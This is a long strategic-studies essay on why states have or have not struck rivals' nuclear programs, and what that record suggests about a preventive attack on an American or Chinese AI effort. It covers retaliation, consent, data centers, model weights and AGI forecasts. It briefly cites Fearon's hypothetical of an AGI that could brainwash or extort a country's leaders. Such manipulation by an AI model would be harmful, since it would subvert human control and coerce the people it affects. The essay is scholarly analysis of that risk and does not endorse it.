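### The Soviet request over South Africa

The Soviet Union, itself a great power, also sought consent, as smaller states have. In the 1970s it detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. Fuhrmann writes that the Soviets asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, one of South Africa's main nuclear facilities, and that Washington did not respond positively.

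This was probably part of the alarm of August 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States about an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The United States and other Western governments then pressed South Africa not to test. South Africa assured them it would not, and no test followed.

The Soviet Union was strong enough to attack South Africa without anyone's permission, although the distance would have made a raid difficult. It still had a reason to ask for consent, because the United States and its allies had influence in South Africa and could either object to a strike or make one unnecessary. They made one unnecessary, at least for a time, but South Africa later built a small arsenal in secret.

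Kennedy also sounded out Khrushchev in 1963, and the Soviet Union made its own inquiries in 1969 about how another great power would react. None of these inquiries led to a strike, but that does not prove that a refusal was decisive, because a government already confident about attacking would have had less reason to ask. The United States did not wait for Russian or Chinese agreement before bombing Iran.

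### The target's patron

The target's allies may matter as much as the attacker's. Iraq, Syria and Iran all had suppliers and diplomatic supporters, but no great power was willing to fight for them. Iraq had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1981, but Moscow only joined in condemning the raid. North Korea, Syria's partner in the reactor, could not realistically fight Israel, and Russia did not intervene. Iran signed a partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025, but it did not commit either country to defend the other.

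Several programs that escaped attack had stronger backing. In 1964, American officials had to consider how the Soviet Union would respond to a strike on China. An Indian raid on Kahuta in the 1980s would have hit Pakistan, a partner that Washington needed in Afghanistan. In 1967, both superpowers warned Nasser against attacking Israel.

However, things other than a great-power patron can also protect a program. In 1969 the Soviet Union, China's former patron, threatened to strike China but did not, although no other great power was likely to fight for China.

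A patron can prevent a strike on its client's weapons program without threatening war, by offering the would-be attacker another way to stop the program. Western pressure on South Africa did this in 1977. American pressure on Pakistan was less effective, since a patron that needs its client for something else may not press very hard.

One side's backer can also deter the other's. The Soviet Union could not have attacked Israel in 1981 without risking a war with the United States, even though Washington had not approved the raid. Israel's overall relationship with the United States probably protected it more than American approval of the raid could have. Moscow may instead have cared too little about Iraq's reactor to consider fighting, and the record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

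### Necessary, helpful or merely correlated

Israel's strikes did not have better immediate results when they had more American support, which suggests that consent did not mainly help them to succeed. Israel destroyed the Iraqi reactor without consent and the Syrian one with American toleration. American bombers took part in the 2025 attack on Iran, but the two countries left most of its highly enriched uranium intact. This is probably because Israel needed more help against harder targets, so the operation with the most American support also had the poorest chance of complete success.

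Israel did not need American consent when it could destroy the target itself and live with American anger afterward. Consent mattered more when the attacker lacked the means, as Israel did at Fordow. Taiwan's plan for commando raids in 1963 depended on American aircraft, and Libya found no partner for a raid on Dimona. In these cases the great power had influence mainly because it could withhold something the attacker needed.

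In every completed peacetime strike, Israel was the smaller state and the United States was the great power. Another client might face much harsher punishment for acting alone, or have a patron that could stop it more easily. Even Israel might have been punished more harshly in 1981 if Weinberger had won the argument in Washington.

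## Which explanation fits the record

A state may hold back from a strike because a great power objects. Washington's attitude helps explain how Israel carried out its strikes, but the United States needed no great power's permission to attack China in 1964. The other explanations also have gaps. Leaders may hold back because they expect nuclear or conventional retaliation, because they cannot find or destroy the program, because the bomb would shift little power, or because law, morality or domestic politics stands in the way.

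The table shows how strongly each of these reasons for restraint applied in the main cases. "Yes" means the attacker had a strong reason of that kind to hold back, "some" means it had a weaker or disputed one, and "no" means it had little or none. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Target and attacker | Struck? | Nuclear reply | Conventional reply | Hard to find or destroy | Small power shift | Great-power objection | Norms or domestic politics |
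|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1981, Israel | Struck | No | No | No | No | Some | Some |
| Syria 2007, Israel | Struck | No | Some | No | No | No | No |
| Iran 2025, Israel and United States | Struck | No | Yes | Some | No | No | Some |
| Soviet Union 1945–49, United States | Not struck | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Soviet Union 1950–54, United States | Not struck | Some | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some |
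| China 1963–64, United States | Not struck | No | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Israel 1967, Egypt | Not struck | No | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | No |
| China 1969, Soviet Union | Not struck | Some | Yes | Some | No | Some | No |
| Pakistan 1981–84, India | Not struck | No | Yes | No | Some | Some | Some |
| North Korea 1994, United States | Not struck | No | Yes | Some | No | Some | Some |
| North Korea 2017, United States | Not struck | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Some |

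The threat of conventional retaliation best separates the strikes from the cases of restraint. The attacker had strong reason to fear retaliation in all eight cases of restraint, but in only one of the three strikes. However, anyone who rates these cases already knows how they ended, and can easily find the fear convincing when the attacker held back.

The three states that were struck lacked nearly every protection, and these weaknesses tend to go together. A poor state tends to build one reactor instead of several, cannot defend it, can do limited harm in return and has little to offer a patron. A bomb also increases a weak state's power the most, which gives its enemy more reason to attack. With six explanations and only three struck countries, almost any explanation can be made to fit. States that had some protections but not others are more useful for comparing the explanations, especially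 the Soviet Union before its first bomb and North Korea in 1994.

### The Soviet Union before and after its first bomb

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind against an attack, and no stronger power existed to forbid one. A Soviet bomb would also shift power greatly by ending the American monopoly. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, recalls that Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others voiced an argument for the West to attack Stalin while the monopoly lasted.

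According to the study, Americans' moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not start one. The study also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who thought Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler.

Prebeck argues that the United States couldn't have carried out a preventive attack on the Soviet Union anyway. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they needed 400 atomic bombs to succeed in a war with it, and the head of Strategic Air Command thought 200 would do. The United States had about 13. Only 27 of its B-29 bombers could carry them, no fighter could escort the bombers deep into Russia, and the crews had to see their targets to hit them. American intelligence also knew little about what to hit. Its best photographs and records came from the German army, which had never occupied the regions where most of the strategic targets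 lay.

The estimate of 400 bombs was for winning a war. A strike on the Soviet nuclear program alone would have needed far fewer, but it would have required knowing where the program was. It would probably also have started the larger war, because the Soviet army was within reach of Western Europe.

American planners took this last danger seriously, because the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and still lost the countries it was trying to protect. In May 1949 the *Harmon Report*, a military study of what an atomic offensive would achieve, concluded that bombing would not "seriously" impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and that Soviet strength would decline only afterward. According to an extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, the Joint Chiefs believed a year later that the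 Soviet Union could overrun nearly all of Western Europe, except possibly Scandinavia and the Iberian Peninsula.

Loose talk of preventive war peaked in 1950, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War. On August 25 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace" and become the first "aggressors for peace". Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times* suspected that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who had been promoting the idea in private, had prompted the speech. President Truman telephoned Matthews to rebuke him. A week later General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a newspaper columnist that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. He lost his post the day the remark appeared in print.

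Prebeck suggests the talk may have been a deliberate bluff, meant to keep Moscow from widening the war in Korea. This is hard to reconcile with Truman's reaction, since he would have had no reason to punish the people who were talking if he had wanted to frighten Stalin this way.

Scholars still dispute how far such thinking reached into the government. After working in the archives, the historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars had realized, and admitted that he had misjudged this himself. His critics accept much of this. But in a discussion of his book *The Cold War and After* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Richard Betts objects that Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive and preemptive war, and Jost Dülffer thinks that striking first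 was never more than a secondary option against the Soviet Union. Betts's distinction matters here because, as Stephen Schuker writes in the same discussion, NATO strategists had embraced a nuclear first strike by the mid-1950s as the best way to defend Europe. Schuker calls this preemptive war, and such a plan is not evidence of a wish to destroy the Soviet arsenal in peacetime.

Official planning documents from the time lean against preventive war but don't dismiss it as absurd. *NSC 68*, the policy paper Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, stated that the United States had enough atomic strength to deliver "a powerful blow" and open the way to victory in a long war. The paper considered war as one of four strategies but rejected it as inadequate and dangerous, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. It recommended a military build-up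 instead.

The paper also estimated when the American advantage would end. The passage on Soviet weapons in *Excerpts from NSC-68* treats a stockpile of 200 bombs as the critical point, assuming that about half would reach their targets, and predicts that the Soviet Union would have that many by mid-1954. The table compares the paper's forecasts with estimates that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in 1989 and Prebeck reproduces.

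| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons (1989 estimate) | Soviet weapons (1950 forecast, midyear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 250 | 1 | – |
| 1950 | 350 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 650 | 25 | 25–40 |
| 1952 | 1,000 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,350 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,950 | 150 | 200 |

By these numbers, the United States passed the Joint Chiefs' 1947 requirement of 400 bombs around 1951, when the Soviet Union had about 25. American leaders almost never had enough weapons for the war they expected while they could still rule out nuclear retaliation.

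The idea persisted in the Air Force for several more years. The U.S. Air Force's *War Gaming Project Control* (1954) records that in 1953 the service told its Air University to work out how the United States could "control Russia" so that Soviet behavior would fit American policy, and that by July 1954 it was arranging to war-game the result. A month later President Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the press report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*. He had been less categorical in a private 1953 letter on the cost of deterring Moscow.

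By then the public also opposed preventive war. In a September 1954 Gallup poll, 76 percent disagreed that the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 13 percent agreed. This poll is not comparable to one from 1949 in which 70 percent favored the first use of atomic weapons, though Prebeck sees a reversal between the two. Someone can favor first use in a war that the other side began.

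Moral aversion to preventive strikes was probably real, and Truman and Eisenhower both spoke and acted in line with it. But it explains the wider record poorly. The United States seriously studied an attack on China a decade later, invaded Iraq in 2003 and bombed Iran in 2025. If moral aversion were the main explanation, American values would have to have changed a great deal. A simpler explanation is that Iraq in 2003, unlike the Soviet Union, could not have overrun Western Europe.

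Neither fear of nuclear retaliation nor a lack of great-power consent can explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program before 1949. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the question of consent did not arise. The case also counts against the idea that a large enough power shift leads to attack no matter how the target can respond. The remaining explanations are fear for Western Europe, ignorance of the targets and reluctance to start a war, and the record does not show which mattered most. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, the United States had another reason not to attack.

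### North Korea from 1994 to 2017

North Korea was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and its program centered on one known complex at Yongbyon. The 1994 crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean plants and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. William Perry, then the American defense secretary, later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

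North Korea met most of the conditions for a strike. It probably had no usable weapon, though American analysts thought it might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two. Its aircraft could not have stopped American bombers for long. But Seoul lies about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery and rockets, and more than ten million people lived there. South Korea would have suffered most of the retaliation, and Fuhrmann writes that any American operation would probably have needed its cooperation.

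The artillery alone does not fully explain why no strike took place. Perry's remark suggests that Washington might have accepted the risk if diplomacy had failed. Diplomacy succeeded for a time, because North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze the plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. Even South Korea, which the artillery threatened, had considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991.

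The years after the agreement collapsed are a better test. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and soon restarted its reactor. That March, the United States invaded Iraq, partly over a nuclear program that no longer existed. North Korea was also weak and hostile to Washington, and it had a real program whose main site was known. It had not yet tested a bomb. The United States chose to negotiate, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

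The contrast between Iraq and North Korea fits the idea that the threat to Seoul mattered, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The war in Iraq soon tied down much of the American army. China bordered North Korea and had a treaty obligation to defend it. American officials also could not be sure that the North had no bomb, so fear of nuclear weapons may have played a small part even then.

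In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could apparently reach the American mainland and carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test. President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" but did not attack, and in 2018 he met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. North Korea's nuclear weapons gave Trump a new reason for caution, but they cannot explain why earlier presidents had been cautious. Seoul was still as exposed to North Korean artillery as it had been in 1994, and that threat had protected North Korea while it built a stronger deterrent in its nuclear weapons.

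### Attacks on states that already have the bomb

Nuclear weapons do not make a state safe from every attack, and they have not kept the states that have them out of wars. Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had the bomb. With nine nuclear-armed states in a world of almost 200, there are about ten times as many pairs of non-nuclear states as mixed pairs, so mixed pairs have fought far more often relative to their number. Much of that difference must arise because the nuclear-armed states include the strongest military powers, which fight more often and farther from home.

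The weaker side often started the confrontation. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, each before it had a nuclear bomb. In October 1973, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, Egypt and Syria launched a large assault on Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967.

Avey argues that a non-nuclear state can keep a war below the level at which nuclear weapons would be worth using. Even a state with a nuclear monopoly has reasons not to use them, since a nuclear strike may destroy what the war is about, harm or alienate friends, bring in new enemies and encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. The challenger gambles that these drawbacks will outweigh the benefits of a strike as long as it does not threaten the other side's survival. Avey therefore predicts, counterintuitively, that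 most such wars will involve challengers with weak conventional forces, because a strong challenger is dangerous enough to make a nuclear strike tempting. He also expects that the nuclear-armed side will not face major dangers to its territory, government or critical military assets.

The 1973 war fits this explanation reasonably well, since the fighting took place mainly on occupied land. Some later attacks came closer to what a nuclear-armed state might be expected to protect whatever the consequences.

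Iraq aimed Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. Of all the attacks on nuclear-armed states, this came closest to a strike on a weapons program. But a few inaccurate missiles with conventional warheads could not have ended Israel's program, and Iraq was also firing at Israeli cities, hoping to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition against Iraq.

Ukraine went further on June 1, 2025, when it used drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack long-range bombers on several air bases. Some of the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, so a non-nuclear state had deliberately destroyed aircraft that its enemy could have used in a nuclear attack. This is hard to reconcile with Avey's 2019 prediction about critical military assets. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to hit the bombers, which had been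 firing conventional missiles at its cities for years, and the attack did not affect Russia's submarines or land-based missiles.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. India first struck what it called militant camps, in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir the month before. The two countries then attacked each other's air bases until they agreed to a ceasefire. Their nuclear arsenals did not prevent air strikes deep inside Pakistan, though they may have helped keep the fighting short.

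None of the attackers in 1973, 1991 and 2025 was trying to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons. A state that thinks it is about to lose its arsenal has a strong reason to use it first, but a state whose air base is raided still has its arsenal and a good reason to keep it in reserve. These attacks therefore show that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, but they leave open whether such weapons deter an attempt to disarm their owner. No state is known to have openly made such an attempt.

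### What is left of premise 3

If premise 3 means that fear of nuclear retaliation explains the pattern, it is wrong about most of the record. The target had nuclear weapons that the attacker knew about in only three of the eight cases of restraint: the Soviet Union after 1949, China in 1969 and North Korea in 2017. All three had escaped attack before they had nuclear weapons.

If the premise covers every kind of retaliation, Iran is difficult to explain. Israel attacked in 2025 although it expected hundreds of missiles in return, apparently because it thought it could contain the damage. Nobody could have promised to contain the damage to Seoul, or to Western Europe in 1949. India's air defenses could not reliably keep Pakistani F-16s away from the reactors at Trombay.

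So the record better fits a narrower version of the premise, that governments tend to give up a peacetime strike when they expect that they could not contain the retaliation against themselves or an ally. This would be circular if "could not contain" meant only that the attacker held back, but several of the estimates of retaliation date from before the outcome was known. The *Harmon Report* and the Indian air force's study of Kahuta both warned of a larger war before any decision to strike, and Israel planned to stay silent about its 2007 strike on Syria to avoid one.

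The American attack on Iran in 2026 is the main evidence against even this version, because the United States could not contain the harm Iran did in the Strait of Hormuz. It seems more likely that Trump misjudged this risk than that he knowingly accepted it. If he did accept it, the premise needs another exception. If he misjudged it, the premise still holds as a claim about what leaders believe, but the ability to retaliate then protects a state only when its enemy judges the risk correctly.

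Other causes also matter. Robert Johnson's case against bombing China, for example, did not depend on fear of retaliation. But no other single explanation fits the cases as well. Military feasibility is a weaker explanation because India could probably have destroyed Kahuta and did not try, while Israel and the United States attacked Iran without being able to destroy its uranium. American consent is also weaker, because Israel struck Iraq without it.

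The narrower premise implies that a large, secure nuclear arsenal should deter a disarming strike, because it is the clearest example of retaliation that an attacker cannot contain. But this is an inference from cases in which something else deterred the attacker. The nuclear-armed states in the table also had huge armies or a hostage city within range, and no state in the record had only nuclear weapons to protect it.

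## A strike on a great power's AI effort, condition by condition

None of the three countries whose nuclear programs were attacked in peacetime could destroy the attacker's cities. The United States and China can destroy each other's cities. An AI effort also differs physically from a nuclear program.

| Condition | Iraq, Syria and Iran | American or Chinese AI effort |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Conventional only | Nuclear, even after absorbing an attack |
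| Air defense | Could not keep attackers out | Could resist an air campaign, but not stop every missile |
| Destructibility | One reactor each in Iraq and Syria; several plants and hidden uranium in Iran | Many sites, plus software and skills that bombs may miss |
| Power shift | Large, because a weak state gains most from a bomb | Unknown, and experts disagree about it |
| Great-power consent | Israel had American toleration in two of three cases | Neither country needs anyone's permission |
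| Justification | Suspicion of a banned weapons program | No treaty against training AI models |

The states whose nuclear programs were attacked were weak in the sense that they could not stop the attack. By that standard, even the United States and China are partly weak, since some long-range missiles would probably get through their defenses. Their ability to retaliate protects them more than their ability to block a strike.

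### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, whose 1995 model treats preventive war as a commitment problem, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as they are now. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons first or build an almost perfect defense.

A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. AGI might greatly improve sensors and planning, but thousands of steps would still have to work the first time, without a realistic test. A strike that depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would succeed only 37 percent of the time. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the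 weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also prepare by isolating those systems more strictly from outside networks.

Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Missiles that change course at random are very hard to track in large numbers, and decoys make this harder. A country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Fearon is not sure what could be done about an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the most pressing problem.

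If Fearon is right, the expected harm from retaliation (r × H) stays high despite AGI, and the feared loss (L) is smaller than many people assume, because the loser of the race could still deter an invasion. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a preemptive attack.

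L would still not be zero, because AGI could weaken the loser's bargaining position without making conquest possible. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also assumes that the loser keeps its nuclear forces well protected, which may require an expensive and dangerous arms race.

### Attacks too small for a nuclear reply

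Nuclear threats work because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. They are much less credible as a response to minor damage, so Karl Mueller, in the same volume, expects them to deter large attacks on AI infrastructure but not limited or deniable ones.

Mueller doubts that the obvious alternative, threatening retaliation in kind, would be enough. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice part of its own AI sector to damage a more advanced one. Announcing exactly which attacks would bring retaliation can make the threat more credible, but the rival then learns how far it can safely go. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. A country couldn't bomb American data centers anonymously, but it might be able to hide its role in a cyberattack or sabotage.

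Attacks that are easy to hide usually do less damage. But Mueller points out that poor prospects deter an attack only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. Suppose a covert operation would avert 5 percent of a feared loss of 100 units. Carrying it out would take 1 unit and bring a 10 percent chance of non-nuclear retaliation that would do 20 units of harm. The expected gain is 5 units and the expected loss is 3, so the operation is worthwhile even though it achieves little.

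Israel bombed the Osirak reactor after sabotage failed to stop the project. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that next step would be the kind of open attack that nuclear weapons do deter. A government might stop at sabotage, or it might keep increasing the sabotage until it crossed a threshold it had misjudged.

Data centers abroad are also more exposed than those at home. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already under attack, so this was not a preventive strike, and it had less to lose than a peacetime attacker would. But the attack showed that America's nuclear arsenal does not protect every American-owned site.

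### What an attacker could destroy

In 1981 Israel could halt Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb by destroying one building. An AI effort has several parts, and bombing would affect them very differently.

| Part of an AI effort | Closest nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power supply | Reactor or enrichment plant | There are many, and companies can move work between them |
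| Chips | Centrifuges | Civilian industry makes and uses them in huge numbers |
| Model weights | Enriched uranium | Anyone with access can copy them |
| Researchers and engineers | Nuclear scientists | Many work for private companies and could continue elsewhere |

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the product of all the computing used to train it. Like Iran's cylinders of uranium, they are easy to move and hard to find. Unlike uranium, they can be copied, and a single surviving copy preserves the whole model. An attack on data centers after training would therefore limit how many copies of the model a country could run, but would not eliminate it. An attack during training could interrupt it, though the developer could resume from a saved version if it had kept one elsewhere and still had enough computing power.

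The delay would depend on how much capacity survived and how fast the country was building more. If its capacity doubled every year both before and after the attack, the loss would delay the country as follows.

| Share of computing destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | About 4 months |
| 50 percent | 1 year |
| 90 percent | 3 years and 4 months |

The real delay could be longer if the attack also damaged chip factories or power plants, or shorter if the government took over computers used for other purposes. A four-month delay would have been nearly worthless in most of the nuclear cases, but in a close AI race it might be long enough for the attacker to get ahead. So s, the share of the loss that a strike averts, depends partly on how close each side thinks it is to finishing and on whether finishing first matters.

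Analysts disagree about how concentrated the targets are. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector make it hard to attack effectively, although he warns that companies may resist paying for more protection. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, whose 2025 RAND study examined preventive attack, worry about "hyperscaling", the building of ever larger data centers. They recommend spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centers so that progress does not depend on "a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes" (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research).

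These views are compatible. A country's total computing may be spread over many sites while its most advanced training depends on a handful of them. An attacker who wanted to delay the next model would target that handful, but one who wanted to stop the country from using AI at all would have to hit far more. An attack meant only to delay looks more like the strike on Osirak, except that the target could rebuild with chips and expertise it already had.

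The attacker would also have trouble knowing what it was hitting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities, while civilian and military AI are often nearly identical. Satellite images can show a large data center but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Destroying it would probably disrupt civilian services too, adding to the political damage to the attacker.

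### Permission and justification

Another country's consent mattered in the nuclear cases mainly when a smaller state lacked the means to attack alone. The United States and China could each attack the other without help. Other countries still matter, because some of the chips and data centers an AI effort depends on are abroad. Bombing those sites would do more damage to the effort but would also bring more states into the war.

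A strike would be harder to justify than any in the record. In 1964 the State Department's Robert Johnson could not find a convincing case for bombing even factories making material for Chinese nuclear weapons. Training an AI model is a commercial activity that many countries practice openly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". This argument is persuasive as long as leaders see the activity as harmless, but a government considering a strike would no longer see it that way.

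### Why beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts

After Hiroshima, every government knew roughly what a nuclear weapon could do. A preventive strike on an AGI project would have to come before anyone had seen how AGI would affect the balance of power, so the attacker would be acting on a forecast.

That forecast could be too low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. This would make preventive war less likely but leave governments unprepared for other dangers.

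It could also be far too high. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI could provide a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a state get its way in every important matter indefinitely. The state would also need to reduce the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But they argue that a rival might attack anyway if it believed that the United States was about to get such an advantage and might use it to end the rival's existence as an independent state. They add that a government could accept the risk of nuclear war to prevent this.

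A rival may also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, even though a private company built it. An American company could therefore alarm Beijing without any decision by the US government.

Reassurance runs into the same commitment problem as in the nuclear cases. The United States could promise not to exploit an advantage, but if AI made it enormously richer, a penalty that looks large today might be too trivial to stop it from breaking the promise. Its intentions could also change, because voters chose new leaders or the old ones found their new power tempting. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could help. A rival needs less convincing if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one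 and how it would use it.

The expected speed of change matters too, because in Powell's theory a rising state can compensate its rival for a slow power shift but not for a sudden one. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. These forecasts are about different things, since a model can become very capable long before an army learns to use it. A frightened government might strike before finding out how long that takes.

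Officials may have little time to work out which view is right. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether the breakthrough would give China a lasting advantage.

### What Burdette and Demelash found

Burdette and Demelash examine when beliefs like these could lead to war. They assume that progress toward AGI continues and ask how governments would respond. The four variables they identify correspond closely to the terms of the decision rule.

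| Variable in the study | Term in the decision rule |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | L, the feared loss |
| How effective different preventive strategies would be | s, the share of the loss averted |
| What those strategies would cost | C and r × H |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | L, since a hostile rival is more likely to exploit its strength |

The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, even if it never attacks. It helps explain why the United States considered bombing China's nuclear program but not Britain's.

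The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. Burdette and Demelash find war unlikely, but more likely when a state that has AGI wants to keep its monopoly than when a state that is behind wants to prevent a monopoly.

The decision rule suggests two reasons why a state that already has AGI may be more likely to strike than one that is behind. It knows more about what the technology can do, so it is less likely to dismiss the danger of a rival getting it. It may also hope that its new capabilities will make an attack more effective and retaliation less harmful. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a threat that may never appear.

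The nuclear record offers only limited support. The United States did not use force to preserve its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when it had too few bombs and could not protect Western Europe. A state with an AGI monopoly might be in a stronger position, but if Fearon is right, it still could not rule out nuclear retaliation. It could also try to stay ahead by improving its AI faster, or slow its rival with cyberattacks.

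The weaker side might also attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and lost disastrously. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race. But Japan did not have to fear nuclear weapons when it attacked.

According to the RAND study, as quoted by Clark, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect the first mover's lead to last. Clark sees a dilemma, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war or coercion, but recognizes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

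### How large the feared loss would have to be

Under the decision rule, a strike is worthwhile if s × L > C + r × H. In the earlier example of a nuclear-armed great power, the feared loss (L) had to exceed about 1,067, compared with 1,000 for the harm from retaliation (H). For an AI effort, the attacker would be especially unsure how much a strike would achieve (s) and how likely it was to bring retaliation (r). The next table shows how large L must be for different values of s and r. As before, C is 20 and H is 1,000, and all the numbers are invented.

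| Chance of retaliation (r) | Strike averts 10 percent of the loss | Strike averts 30 percent | Strike averts 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 3,200 | 1,067 | 457 |
| 10 percent | 1,200 | 400 | 171 |
| 3 percent | 500 | 167 | 71 |
| 1 percent | 300 | 100 | 43 |

In the top left corner of the table, the attacker would have to fear something more than three times as bad as nuclear retaliation to justify a strike, which is hard to imagine. In the bottom right, fear of a serious economic setback might be enough. A spread-out AI effort belongs toward the left of the table, and an open attack on a great power's homeland probably belongs in the upper rows.

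Doubts about AGI also reduce L, the feared loss, quickly. Suppose a leader considers the destruction of the state as bad as a nuclear attack, a loss of 1,000. The leader sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the rival will get one if it is, and an even chance that the rival will then use it to destroy the state. The feared loss is one-eighth of 1,000, or 125. If a strike would avert 30 percent of that loss, the leader should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 2 percent. If it would avert only 10 percent, the strike's direct cost would exceed its benefit even with no chance of retaliation.

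For a leader who was certain on all three points, the feared loss would be 1,000. A strike that averted 30 percent of it would be worthwhile if the chance of retaliation were below 28 percent. The two examples differ only in the leader's confidence in a forecast, since both countries have the same weapons and data centers in each.

Such confidence would probably also make retaliation more likely. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army. If both governments think AGI will decide their future, the target of a strike has as much at stake as the attacker, so an attacker that raises its estimate of L should also raise its estimate of r. The situation may be most dangerous when the attacker thinks AGI is decisive but believes its rival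 doesn't.

### Who believes the stakes are that high

A few American analysts have described losses large enough to make a strike conceivable. In 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might produce "a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Fearon's chapter disputes a written version of the same claim. Patell and Guest cite others who argue that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage.

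Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has gone further and discussed an actual strike. He told an online event that the United States should prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers, to keep China from reaching AGI first, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*. He wanted government agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such a step. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless.

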